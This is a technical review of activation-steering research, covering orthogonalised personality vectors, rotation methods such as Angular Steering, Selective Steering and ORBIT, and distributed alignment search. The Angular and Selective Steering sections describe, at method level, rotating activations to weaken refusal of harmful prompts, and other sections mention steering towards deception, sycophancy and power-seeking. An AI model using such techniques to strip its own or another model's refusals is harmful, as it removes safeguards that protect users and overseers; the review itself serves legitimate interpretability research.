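Partial projection turns b by 16 degrees, leaves a unchanged, and removes less than half of the cosine between them. Symmetric orthonormalisation removes all of it by turning both vectors by 18 degrees, while Gram–Schmidt turns one of them by 37. After the symmetric method, each new vector can still overlap with the other's original. The new a, for example, has a cosine of 0.32 with the original b.

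### Effects on the target and on other traits

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Each cell contains the effect on the steered trait, followed by the largest effect on any other trait.

| Trait steered | Unchanged | Partial projection | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 3.0; neuroticism −3.4 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; neuroticism −2.7 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 |
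| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.6; neuroticism −2.4 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.2; openness 2.6 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.1; agreeableness −3.2 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 |

With the original vectors, the largest effect on another trait was often as big as the effect on the target trait. For openness, symmetric orthonormalisation shrank this cross-effect from −3.5 to −3.0, but the target effect also fell, from 3.1 to 2.9. For agreeableness, the largest cross-effect was 2.8 on conscientiousness before orthonormalisation and −3.1 on neuroticism after it. The average size of the largest cross-effect over the five traits fell from 3.1 to 2.9.

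In Ministral-8B the same average fell from 2.6 to 2.2. The neuroticism vector hardly worked in that model, raising neuroticism by 0.7 in its original form and by 0.1 after orthonormalisation.

Each row's average probably comes from only eight to ten questions about the steered trait. The results are multiples of 1/10 for openness, 1/9 for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 1/8 for extraversion and neuroticism. This matches the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which has 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8 questions on these traits.

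Soft whitening and the symmetric treatment turned out to be practically the same, so the difference between their results gives a rough idea of the noise. After soft whitening, the vectors had cosines below 10⁻⁸ and were exactly as close to the originals as the symmetric vectors were, so γ must have been practically zero. The two sets of results in Llama-3-8B still differ by up to 0.25. The drop of 0.2 in the openness effect is within that range, but the drop of 0.5 in its largest cross-effect is about twice as large.

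### Gram–Schmidt and reversed vectors

Gram–Schmidt seemed to damage the vectors most. In Llama-3-8B, the conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.0, and the extraversion vector lowered extraversion by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the damage to the order of the projections.

A simpler explanation is that some vectors came out with the wrong sign. Retention, which appears to be the cosine between a treated vector and its original, ranged from −1.00 to 0.63, and −1.00 means that a vector was exactly reversed. Gram–Schmidt can't reverse a vector, because what remains of it always has a positive dot product with the original. But Bhandari and colleagues list QR decomposition as their method, and standard software for this equivalent calculation can return vectors with either sign.

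If so, reversing the two vectors again would make each raise its own trait by about 3 points. Gram–Schmidt would then look better than the other methods in Llama-3-8B. Its average cross-effect, ignoring signs, was 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the symmetric method. Its agreeableness vector raised agreeableness by 2.7 and lowered neuroticism by only 1.0. But its neuroticism vector still lowered agreeableness by 3.4, almost as much as it changed neuroticism.

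### How perpendicular vectors can share an effect

The vectors used to steer the model may not have been perpendicular. Before steering, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues projected every trait vector onto a few shared axes to reduce noise. They aimed to keep over 95% of the variation among the traits, and in Llama-3-8B three axes kept 96%. The later study used the same subspace for all six treatments. If it projected the five orthonormalised vectors onto three axes, some of the overlap must have returned, since at most three vectors can be mutually perpendicular in three dimensions.

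The overlap would be substantial. For five unit vectors in three dimensions, the root mean square of the cosines between them is at least 0.41, and the original trait vectors had a value of 0.42. Under this reading, orthonormalisation could hardly have reduced the overall overlap, which would explain why behaviour changed so little. Measuring the cosines after the projection would show whether this reading is correct.

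Even perpendicular vectors can all have a component along the same direction. Suppose the five trait vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and let g be a unit vector in their span that represents something common to all five traits, such as a positive tone. The squares of the trait vectors' components along g add up to 1, so if the components are equal, each is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

For comparison, suppose the five original vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.4 after neuroticism is reversed. Each then has a cosine of 0.72 with their common average. Symmetric orthonormalisation reduces this to 0.45, so adding any of the new vectors still makes the tone more positive. Removing the tone requires projecting g out of each trait vector separately, which orthogonalising the traits against one another doesn't do.

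There is evidence for such a shared direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed difference vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, using stories that expressed one concept or the other. In Qwen3-8B, a single direction accounted for 24% of the vectors' total squared length and separated broadly good concepts, such as earning trust, from bad ones, such as exploitation. The average of the concept vectors was closely aligned with this direction and had a cosine of about 0.3 with a direction computed separately from five-star and one-star product reviews.

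### The judge's own associations

Some of the cross-effects may come from how the judge rates answers. The judging instructions in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* list "positive affect" as a sign of extraversion and "negative affect" as a sign of neuroticism. If the later study used the same instructions, a more cheerful answer would score higher on extraversion and lower on neuroticism, even if the model was no more sociable.

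The questions make this more likely, because the judge apparently had to rate neuroticism from answers about topics such as trying new painting techniques. Such answers may contain little direct evidence of anxiety, so the judge could rely more on general associations between traits.

But a judge that gave pleasant answers higher marks on every trait would not produce the whole pattern. With the symmetric vectors in Llama-3-8B, steering towards conscientiousness raised agreeableness by 2.6 but lowered extraversion by 1.1. Any associations behind the pattern would have to be more specific than good and bad.

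The steered texts also contain real signs of other traits. In one example from the 2025 study, subtracting the openness vector produced an answer that described a preference for familiar routines and added "I'm not very good at trying new things," which expresses self-doubt as well as low openness. With the conscientiousness vector subtracted, the model wrote that it planned to copy an essay from the internet, would probably fail and couldn't think straight. Human readers would probably notice the distress too.

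The effect on neuroticism seems to come mostly from subtracting the openness vector. The original vector had an effect of −3.5 on neuroticism. Since ratings can't go below 1, the answers with the vector subtracted must have averaged at least 4.5 out of 5. The unsteered Llama-3-8B scored only 1.6 on neuroticism questions in the 2025 study, so subtracting the vector made the model sound very anxious, while adding it could lower the score only a little. Reporting the results for addition and subtraction separately would show this, and testing a random vector of the same length would show whether any strong disturbance makes the text sound distressed.

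Researchers could test the judge on human-written texts that vary the traits independently, such as anxious but sociable replies and calm but solitary ones. If the judge still rated the sociable replies as less neurotic, the researchers could estimate its bias and correct for it.

### Loss of fluency

Bhandari and colleagues also report less fluent text after every treatment. When they added the openness vector to Llama-3-8B, fluency fell from 5.0 out of 5 with the original vector to about 4.4 with the symmetric one. When they subtracted it, fluency fell from 3.8 to about 2.8. Extraversion had the largest decline, from 4.9 to 3.8 for addition and from 4.3 to 3.6 for subtraction. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that orthogonalisation removes something the traits share that the model needs for fluent writing.

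Their own comparison gives some reason to doubt this. For openness, selective and partial projection reduced fluency as much as the symmetric method, although they left cosines of up to 0.47 and 0.53 between the vectors. If the loss came from removing shared components, it should have been smaller when more of them remained.

The baseline scores also came from the 2025 study, where the openness vector changed openness by only 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 in the later study. Stronger steering may therefore explain some of the lost fluency for openness. The effects on extraversion were equally strong in both studies, so stronger steering doesn't explain the lost fluency for that trait.

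In the 2025 study's printed instructions for rating fluency, the judge's task is to rate how strongly the answer shows the trait, with no mention of fluency. This is probably a printing error. With the neuroticism vector subtracted, Llama-3-8B scored 1.0 for neuroticism and 5.0 for fluency, which would make little sense if both scores measured the trait.

### Removing only the large overlaps

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues had already tried making all five vectors perpendicular. They report that this substantially reduced steering strength, though they give no figures, so they orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Openness and extraversion qualify, as do agreeableness and neuroticism if the sign is ignored. They attribute the drop to some traits sharing content that the model needs to respond sensibly to the vector.

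The later study did not find this drop. Its symmetric vectors changed their targets about as much as the originals did. The difference in method may explain the disagreement. The 2025 study attributes the drop to vectors that kept too little of their original direction. The symmetric vectors all had cosines of at least 0.83 with their originals, while Gram–Schmidt can rotate the last vectors in the sequence much further.

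The 2025 workshop paper *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found that Gram–Schmidt removed the overlap between trait vectors but barely changed behaviour. It compared the Big Five, the Myers–Briggs personality types and an ad hoc collection of traits in three model families. The Big Five and Myers–Briggs vectors were already nearly orthogonal. Their effective rank, which measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over independent directions, was 97 to 99% of the maximum, compared with 85% for the ad hoc traits.

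Gram–Schmidt hardly changes vectors that are already nearly perpendicular, so one would expect only a small behavioural change for the two established frameworks. The ad hoc traits are the better test because their vectors overlapped more.

Reported overlaps for similar traits vary between studies, partly because researchers summarise them differently. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gives an average cosine of about 0.09 between trait vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and describes them as weakly correlated. But positive and negative cosines cancel in an average. The ten cosines from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* average 0.01, although their absolute values average 0.39.

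### PERSONA: small cross-effects despite overlap

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much more selective steering with overlapping vectors. They made a separate vector for each end of each of the five traits, such as "nervous" and "calm" for neuroticism. To build each one, they asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions under instructions that encouraged the characteristic and instructions that suppressed it, then computed the difference vector from the replies.

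The nervous and careless vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.601. Adding the nervous vector at a strength of 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The increase in carelessness was 18% of the increase in nervousness.

This is less than the cosine would suggest. If the two vectors are equally long, adding the nervous vector at strength 2 moves activations along the careless direction by 1.2 times the careless vector's length. Adding the careless vector itself at strength 1 moves them a shorter distance, yet it raised carelessness to 83.8. The rest of the nervous vector probably counteracts carelessness, which is plausible because an anxious person may be especially careful.

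Cross-effects also added up when Feng and colleagues combined vectors. At a strength of 1, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both raised it by 8.4, the sum of the two. Unwanted effects that add up this way are easier to predict and correct.

In another test, they kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the strength of the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85 to 98, while extraversion rose only from 84 to 86. The results were similar at four neighbouring layers. Both scores started high, which limited how far either could rise.

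The tests do not cover the largest overlaps. The calm and dependable vectors had a cosine of 0.751, and the calm and careless vectors had a cosine of −0.714. The unsteered model already scored 96 for calmness and 94 for dependability, so adding either vector could show little about its effect on the other trait, and subtracting either would be more informative.

This difference in measurement may also partly explain the contrast with Bhandari and colleagues. Feng and colleagues measured the nervous vector's cross-effect from the unsteered level upwards, whereas Bhandari and colleagues combined addition and subtraction. Subtracting desirable traits seems to produce distressed text.

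Feng and colleagues checked their judge model against three human experts, whose average ratings of 200 answers correlated with the model's at 0.91. But each characteristic had its own 20 answers, apparently rated only for that characteristic, so the check doesn't show whether the judge rates unintended changes correctly.

### Order when setting several traits

Order also matters when setting traits to chosen values instead of adding vectors. If two traits' vectors overlap, setting the second can undo part of the first. Ogasawara and colleagues, who used a change of coordinates to recover some of the warmth lost when reducing sycophancy, tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their traits included seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87.

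Interference was measured by varying the strength of one trait and calculating the standard deviation of the other trait's score. For pairs with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87, adding the original vectors gave an average standard deviation of 1.51. Setting values in the original coordinates gave 0.98 when the measured trait was set first and 0.36 when it was set second. Setting them in the new coordinates gave 0.83 in either order.

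The new coordinates therefore removed the dependence on order but did not reduce average interference, since the mean of 0.98 and 0.36 is 0.67. Most of the improvement over addition seems to come from setting values. For wealth-seeking and myopia (a preference for short-term rewards), whose vectors were almost perpendicular, interference with wealth-seeking also fell, from 0.57 to 0.22.

Another way to control several traits together is to build a vector for the combination. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does this and then measures how much of the joint vector the single-trait vectors can explain. The unexplained part would be missing from any weighted sum of the single-trait vectors, even after orthogonalising them. Joint steering can also use activation rotation, which doesn't require adding vectors.

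### The cost for warmth and empathy

For very similar traits, orthogonalisation discards most of the vector. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between the vectors for warmth and empathy at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B. Orthogonalising the warmth vector against the empathy vector turns it by 71 degrees and leaves √(1 − 0.943²), or 33%, of its length. Restoring the original length then triples the remainder, including its noise.

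The symmetric method divides the rotation equally, so each vector turns by 35 degrees and has a cosine of 0.82 with its original. However, the new warmth vector still has a cosine of 0.58 with the original empathy vector. Using it preserves more warmth but also leaves a good deal of empathy in place.

Whether the remaining third of the warmth vector is usable depends on how much data was used to compute the vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues used 1,000 stories for each side of a concept. When they used only 128, two vectors for the same concept from separate samples typically had a cosine of about 0.92. This implies noise of roughly 28% of each vector's length, nearly as much as the third that orthogonalisation leaves. With all 1,000 stories, the noise falls to about 5%.

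At that precision, warmth and empathy are measurably different directions. For every concept, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. Steering with the remainder would show whether the difference corresponds to a recognisable behaviour, such as a friendly manner with little attention to the user's feelings.

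## Several tones and traits at once: rotating the activations

A developer may want replies that are concise and expert, or cautious and friendly. The simplest approach is to add a difference vector for each attribute (a tone or a trait). But one vector can mask another's effect, or the vectors can partly cancel, and in the personality experiments, orthogonalising them did little to stop one trait from affecting another. Activation rotation instead turns the activation towards the attributes.

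### What goes wrong when vectors are summed

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 7, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21, and the trait with the longest vector changed with depth. Among the tone vectors at layer 14, "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, and "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46.

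If two attribute vectors have length 1 and a cosine of −0.45, their sum has a component of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each, so each attribute gets little more than half the push it would get alone. At a cosine of 0.46, each gets 1.46 times the push. Unequal lengths can make the cancellation worse. With lengths of 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45, the sum's component along the shorter vector is 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, which pushes the model away from that vector's attribute.

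Scaling the vectors to equal length removes the imbalance, but the vectors still overlap. Changing the strength of one affects the other attributes, so the experimenter has to tune all the strengths together.

### Angular Steering: rotation within one plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, developed the rotation for one behaviour at a time. In most current language models, a normalisation step rescales the activation before each attention block and each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). Vu and Nguyen therefore conclude that an activation's direction matters more than its length, and that steering should change only the direction.

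Vu and Nguyen rotate activations within a plane defined by two axes. To find the axes for refusal, they record activations at the last token of harmful and harmless instructions, after each of the two normalisation steps in every layer, and compute a difference vector at each of these points. The first axis, b₁, is the difference vector with the highest average cosine similarity to the others, scaled to length 1. For the second axis, b₂, they run a principal component analysis on all the difference vectors, take the direction along which the vectors vary most, orthogonalise it against b₁ and scale it to length 1. They use the same plane in every layer.

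Let h be an activation and h_P the part of it that lies in the plane. For a chosen angle θ, the steered activation is

h′ = h − h_P + |h_P| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

The vector in brackets has length 1, so the new in-plane part is as long as the old one. The rest of the activation is perpendicular to the plane and does not change. The whole activation therefore keeps its length, by Pythagoras' theorem.

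For example, if the target is the first axis (θ = 0), an in-plane part of (−3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (5, 0). So does every other in-plane part of length 5, such as (3, 4) or (0, −5). The method rotates every in-plane part *to* the same angle, rather than *by* the same angle, so it erases any differences in direction within the plane. If a confound varies within the plane, the rotation overwrites it along with the target.

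Vu and Nguyen show that adding a vector and removing a direction are also rotations if one ignores changes in length. Adding a multiple of the difference vector turns the activation part of the way towards that vector, and removing the vector's direction turns the activation until it is perpendicular to the vector. Both rotations take place in the plane that contains the activation and the difference vector, so the plane differs for every token. Angular Steering uses a fixed plane, so it matches these operations only partly. For example, rotating (3, −4) to 90 degrees gives (0, 5), whereas removing the behaviour's direction (the first axis) gives (0, −4). Both remove the behaviour's component, but Angular Steering also reverses the sign of the second coordinate.

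The methods also differ in where they make the edit. Angular Steering rotates the rescaled copy of the residual stream that each block takes as input, and leaves the stream itself unchanged. This affects the stream only through what the blocks add to it, so Vu and Nguyen repeat the rotation before every block.

The experiments covered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and rotated their activations around a circle in ten-degree steps. Refusal weakened gradually along one part of the circle and returned along another, with the smallest effect in Gemma-2-9B. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models. In separate planes, the method also shifted the tone of replies gradually between sadness and happiness and between calmness and anger.

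Rotating activations in the fixed plane kept the text more stable than rotating them in the plane through each activation. Vu and Nguyen measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, the highest perplexity at any angle was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the other, compared with 2.6 without steering.

Rotation worked less well on smaller models. The two models with 3 billion parameters often produced incoherent text, some of it in the wrong language. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁, largely prevented this. Even so, Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy on general benchmarks along about a third of the circle. Vu and Nguyen suspect that several features share the plane in small models. If so, the choice of plane introduces a confound, probably through b₂, because its construction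 doesn't exclude other behaviours.

### Selective Steering: rotation by an angle, in some layers

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use the same kind of plane but turn every in-plane part by the same angle. The difference matters for tokens that start in different places. A clockwise turn of 127 degrees takes (−3, 4) to (5, 0), but it takes other vectors elsewhere:

| In-plane part | Rotated to the first axis | Rotated by 127° clockwise |
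|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (1.4, −4.8) |
| (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (−3, −4) |

Rotating by an angle preserves the differences between tokens, so it loses no information in the plane. But it can turn a token that already shows the behaviour away from that behaviour, as in the last row.

Dang and Ngo justify the change by arguing that Angular Steering doesn't preserve the activation's length. In their proof, they set θ = 0 and show that the formula changes most activations. They then infer that the length must have changed too, which doesn't follow, because different vectors can have the same length, as (−3, 4) and (5, 0) do. Both methods preserve length, apart from rounding.

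In their experiments, rotating activations by an angle changed refusal far more than rotating them to an angle in the same layers. They attribute this to length, but the comparison can't support that explanation. They also used the same angle for both methods, the one that worked best for rotation by an angle, although it sets the size of the turn in that method and the final position in the other.

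Their choice of layers is better justified. For each layer, they take the mean activation for each class, here harmful and harmless prompts, and compute its dot product with b₁. They steer the layer only if the two dot products have opposite signs. Activations share a large constant offset, and if this offset has a component along b₁, both means can lie on the same side of zero. The sign of a token's component is then a poor indicator of its class.

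In three models, steering the selected layers had a much larger effect on refusal than steering the first half of the layers, the second half or a random half. Steering every layer had an intermediate effect. All these tests again used the angle that worked best for the selected layers, so the gap may be smaller if the angle is tuned separately for each set of layers.

The selective method also did less damage. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems was 70% without steering and 69% with Selective Steering. It fell to 8% with adaptive Angular Steering and to zero with the plain version, each at the angle where it affected refusal most. Because Dang and Ngo changed both the type of rotation and the layers, this result doesn't show how much each change contributed. They also didn't measure whether steering refusal changed other behaviours.

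### Whether the length should stay the same

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the assumption behind these methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. Linear classifiers given only the direction of an activation recognised the concepts about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than guessing. For these concepts, the information is therefore in the direction, as Vu and Nguyen assumed.

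Length still affected the quality of the text, possibly because it determines how much of the original activation remains after steering. For example, suppose an activation of length 1 is perpendicular to the difference vector and is steered until their cosine is 0.7. Adding the difference vector leaves the original part intact and raises the total length to 1/√(1 − 0.7²), or 1.40. Rotating the activation at constant length gives the same direction but shrinks the original part to 0.71.

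Aparin and Gaintseva kept the direction at a cosine of 0.7 and varied only the length of the steered activation. When they made it 1.2 times as long as the original, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the length constant. Concept scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. They tested nothing longer than 1.2 times the original, so a longer activation might do better still. Length mattered much less at weaker settings.

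They suggest that an activation of fixed length has too little room for both the added concept and the rest of the context. This explanation is doubtful because the next block normalises the activation, and so receives the same vector whatever the original length. Length can matter only when later blocks add their updates to the residual stream, since an update of a given size changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. Greater length may therefore help by limiting the damage from those updates.

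This result applies to rotating the whole activation towards a difference vector at a single layer. Angular Steering rotates only the part of the activation within a fixed plane, so it doesn't shrink the part outside the plane. This also limits how strongly it can steer, because the component along the target can never exceed the length of the in-plane part.

### ORBIT: one rotation for several attributes

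Ghasemi and colleagues developed ORBIT (Orthogonal Rotation-Based Intervention Technique) to extend Angular Steering to several attributes. Separate rotations can undo one another, so ORBIT combines them into one.

ORBIT first computes a separate plane for each attribute at each normalisation step. The plane's first axis, b_k for attribute k, is the attribute's difference vector scaled to length 1. The second is the direction along which the differences between individual pairs of prompts vary most, orthogonalised against the first. Angular Steering's second axis instead reflects variation between layers.

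ORBIT then merges the planes into a joint subspace. K attributes give 2K axes, which usually overlap. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes for the same subspace, and ORBIT drops any redundant ones. The perpendicular axes serve only to calculate which part of an activation lies in the subspace. The directions b_k that determine where the activation goes still overlap, so this step does not orthogonalise the attributes.

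While the model writes, ORBIT computes a gate for each attribute at each token:

g_k = max(0, −h·b_k).

The gate is zero if the activation already has a positive component along b_k. Otherwise it equals the size of the negative component. The gates weight the attribute directions in a combined target,

t = (Σ g_k b_k) / |Σ g_k b_k|,

and ORBIT rotates the part of the activation inside the joint subspace, h_in, until it points along t:

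h′ = h − h_in + |h_in| t.

If every gate is zero, the activation does not change. As in Angular Steering, the rotation preserves the activation's total length and leaves its component outside the subspace unchanged.

Rotation can work even when the attribute directions conflict. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of −0.6, and ignore the other axes. An activation whose in-subspace part is (−1, −2) has a component of −1 along both directions. The gates are equal, and the target points along (1, 2). The rotation turns (−1, −2) into (1, 2), which raises both components to 1.

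A token at (−3, 4) has components of −3 and 5. Only the first gate is open, so the rotation produces (5, 0), with components of 5 and −3. The token has gained the missing attribute but lost the one it already had. Applying the rule again would return it to (−3, 4). Ghasemi and colleagues argue that the gates resolve conflicts by favouring whichever attribute is lacking, but the gates don't account for how the rotation affects attributes already present.

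With a single attribute, the size of the gate also has no effect, because it cancels when t is scaled to length 1. A token slightly on the wrong side of zero, such as (−0.1, 5), therefore moves to about (5, 0), while (0.1, 5) stays where it is.

Finally, ORBIT can add a push after the rotation, which Ghasemi and colleagues call a boost:

α Σ g_k δ_k.

Here δ_k is the attribute's difference vector, projected onto the attribute's own plane. The difference vector already lies in that plane, so the projection changes nothing. The boost is therefore ordinary addition of difference vectors, with a strength that depends on how far each token is from showing the attribute, and it also changes the activation's length.

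### Results against summed vectors

Ghasemi and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks. ToneBank has 1,184 questions and five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. TraitFactory has 1,077 questions and 13 traits, but the main tests used only five: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. On each benchmark they steered every combination of one, two or three attributes. GPT-4o-Mini rated how strongly each answer showed the targeted attributes, from 0 to 10, and how coherent it was, from 0 to 100.

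For the comparison, they added the sum of the attributes' difference vectors at one layer, using the largest strength that kept the text coherent. The table gives the average attribute score, with coherence in brackets for the two steering methods.

| Model | Attributes | Unsteered | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 tones | 5.06 | 5.72 (86.2) | 5.94 (88.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 tones | 5.22 | 5.49 (86.1) | 5.79 (88.0) |
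| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 traits | 1.76 | 2.50 (88.0) | 4.03 (89.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 traits | 1.92 | 2.33 (86.3) | 3.75 (90.1) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 tones | 5.07 | 6.00 (85.8) | 6.44 (86.8) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 tones | 5.21 | 5.62 (84.5) | 5.59 (84.2) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 traits | 1.66 | 1.69 (83.9) | 3.44 (89.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 traits | 1.79 | 1.84 (86.2) | 3.18 (88.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 tones | 4.98 | 5.67 (85.7) | 6.09 (88.8) |
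| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 tones | 5.16 | 5.74 (86.8) | 5.65 (87.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 traits | 1.69 | 2.27 (87.8) | 3.36 (89.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 traits | 1.86 | 2.21 (89.3) | 3.83 (88.4) |

ORBIT clearly outscored the summed vectors on traits, where the summed vectors barely changed Qwen's answers. Its advantage on tones was much smaller, and with three tones the summed vectors scored slightly higher in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Overall, ORBIT scored higher in 16 of 18 settings, including all six with a single attribute.

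The average across attributes can rise even when one of them falls. With three tones in Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT improved 48% of the targeted tones in a typical answer, compared with 35% for the summed vectors. The worst tone in each combination fell by an average of 0.99 points with both methods. With three traits, the worst trait rose by 0.24 with ORBIT and fell by 0.14 with the summed vectors. ORBIT therefore balanced the traits better, but it did not reliably produce three tones at once.

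A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescored the answers for Qwen's traits. Its attribute scores correlated with the original scores at 0.775, and it also ranked ORBIT first for two and three traits.

### How much the rotation contributes

The comparison with summed vectors doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because ORBIT acts before every block in every layer while the summed vectors act at one layer, and ORBIT's main results also include the boost. Ghasemi and colleagues explain that repeated addition makes activations too long and spoils the text, whereas rotation can safely act everywhere. But they did not test addition with the same gates in the same places.

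Their tests suggest that the boost produces most of the gain in score. For pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the unsteered model scored 2.13 in this run. Rotation alone raised the score to 2.43, and adding the standard boost raised it to 3.51. The boost accounted for 1.08 of the 1.38 points gained, or 78%. Coherence was 92.9 without steering, 86.2 with rotation alone and 82.2 with the boost. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but cut coherence to 56.6.

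Rotation is weak here because, unlike addition, it can only redirect the part of an activation that is already in the subspace. Two attributes give a subspace of at most four dimensions, and Qwen's activations have 3,584. A random activation would have about √(4/3584), or 3%, of its length in a four-dimensional subspace. Real activations aren't random, but if a model rarely shows deception or sycophancy, its activations may have little in the subspace to rotate.

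Ghasemi and colleagues also tested whether the joint subspace helps. Using the same planes, they applied the rotations one after another, or computed them separately and added or averaged the changes. On Llama-3.2-3B, with empathy and sycophancy as the targets, these simpler combinations raised empathy from 6.75 to at most 7.56 and left sycophancy at about 2. ORBIT reached 8.75 for empathy and 3.44 for sycophancy, with similar coherence.

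For the concise and expert tones, ORBIT averaged 7.03 and the best simple combination averaged 6.91, with both scoring 7.69 on the expert tone. All these averages could have come from only 16 answers per method, so the difference for tones could easily be chance. The larger gain for empathy and sycophancy may not come from the joint subspace, because the simpler combinations don't appear to have had ORBIT's boost. Testing ORBIT on empathy and sycophancy without the boost would show whether the boost explains the gain.

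### Whether untargeted attributes changed

The judge in these tests rates only the targeted attributes and coherence, so Ghasemi and colleagues did not measure cross-effects on the other tones and traits. A model steered towards "casual" could also become more empathetic and still score perfectly on casualness. The tests can therefore show that steering raises several attributes together, but not that it isolates them.

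The geometry gives reason to expect that rotating towards one tone also has some effect on others. After ORBIT rotates an activation towards "casual", the rotated part has a component along "empathetic" equal to 0.46 times the rotated part's length, because the cosine between the two tone vectors is 0.46. Checking for this effect would take little work, since the judge could rate the existing answers from each single-tone test on the other four tones.

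Some of the additional tests partly address the question. On six general benchmarks, accuracy mostly stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered model, which rules out a large loss of ability but not a change in manner. In another test, Ghasemi and colleagues reversed the sign of one direction to make Llama-3.2-3B more casual and less expert. The casual score rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert score fell from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence dropped from 94.7 to 84.4. However, casual language may sound less expert anyway, and they don't report the expert score when they steered only towards "casual". Raising empathy while lowering sycophancy would be a harder test, since a model may express both through agreement and reassurance.

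Any confounds in the difference vectors also carry over into the rotation. To build the expert vector, Ghasemi and colleagues compared an instruction to use an academic tone, advanced terminology and research citations with an instruction to sound like a novice with a simple vocabulary. For the casual vector, they compared friendly, simple language with stiff language and a complex vocabulary. Vocabulary therefore changes with both tones, in opposite directions. Some of the conflict between the vectors may come from these instructions rather than from how the model represents the tones.

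A joint subspace can't remove this confound, because the vectors that define the subspace already contain it. Angular Steering and Selective Steering have the same problem, since their first axis is also a difference vector. Ogasawara and colleagues tried a change of coordinates, but it left warmth and sycophancy entangled. They expect progress to come from more carefully built datasets or from models with cleaner activations. For tones, the data would need expert replies in plain words and casual replies full of technical terms, so that vocabulary averages out of the vectors used to define the subspace.

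## Attributes of cities and people: learning the rotation

A learned rotation uses a set of new axes, which training adjusts until changing the activation along them changes the model's output in the intended way. Unlike Angular Steering and ORBIT, it doesn't start from a difference vector. Most of the evidence comes from tests on facts, such as which country a city is in, because it is easy to check whether the model names the right one.

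### Swapping one coordinate

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). The experimenter hypothesises that the model computes a certain value on the way to its answer, and runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. An orthogonal matrix rotates the activations from both runs into new coordinates. The experimenter copies a few coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back and lets the model finish. If those coordinates hold the hypothesised value, the output should change as the hypothesis predicts.

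Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that reports whether two statements, p and q, are both true. Each input is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = 1 and q = 1. Copying only p from the source should change the output from "false" to "true".

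| Activation | Hidden units | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |
| Base with the source's first unit | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the source's first rotated coordinate | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

Copying the first unit fails because both units mix p with q. Rotating the activations by −20 degrees undoes the mixing, so the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate now changes only p, and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28).

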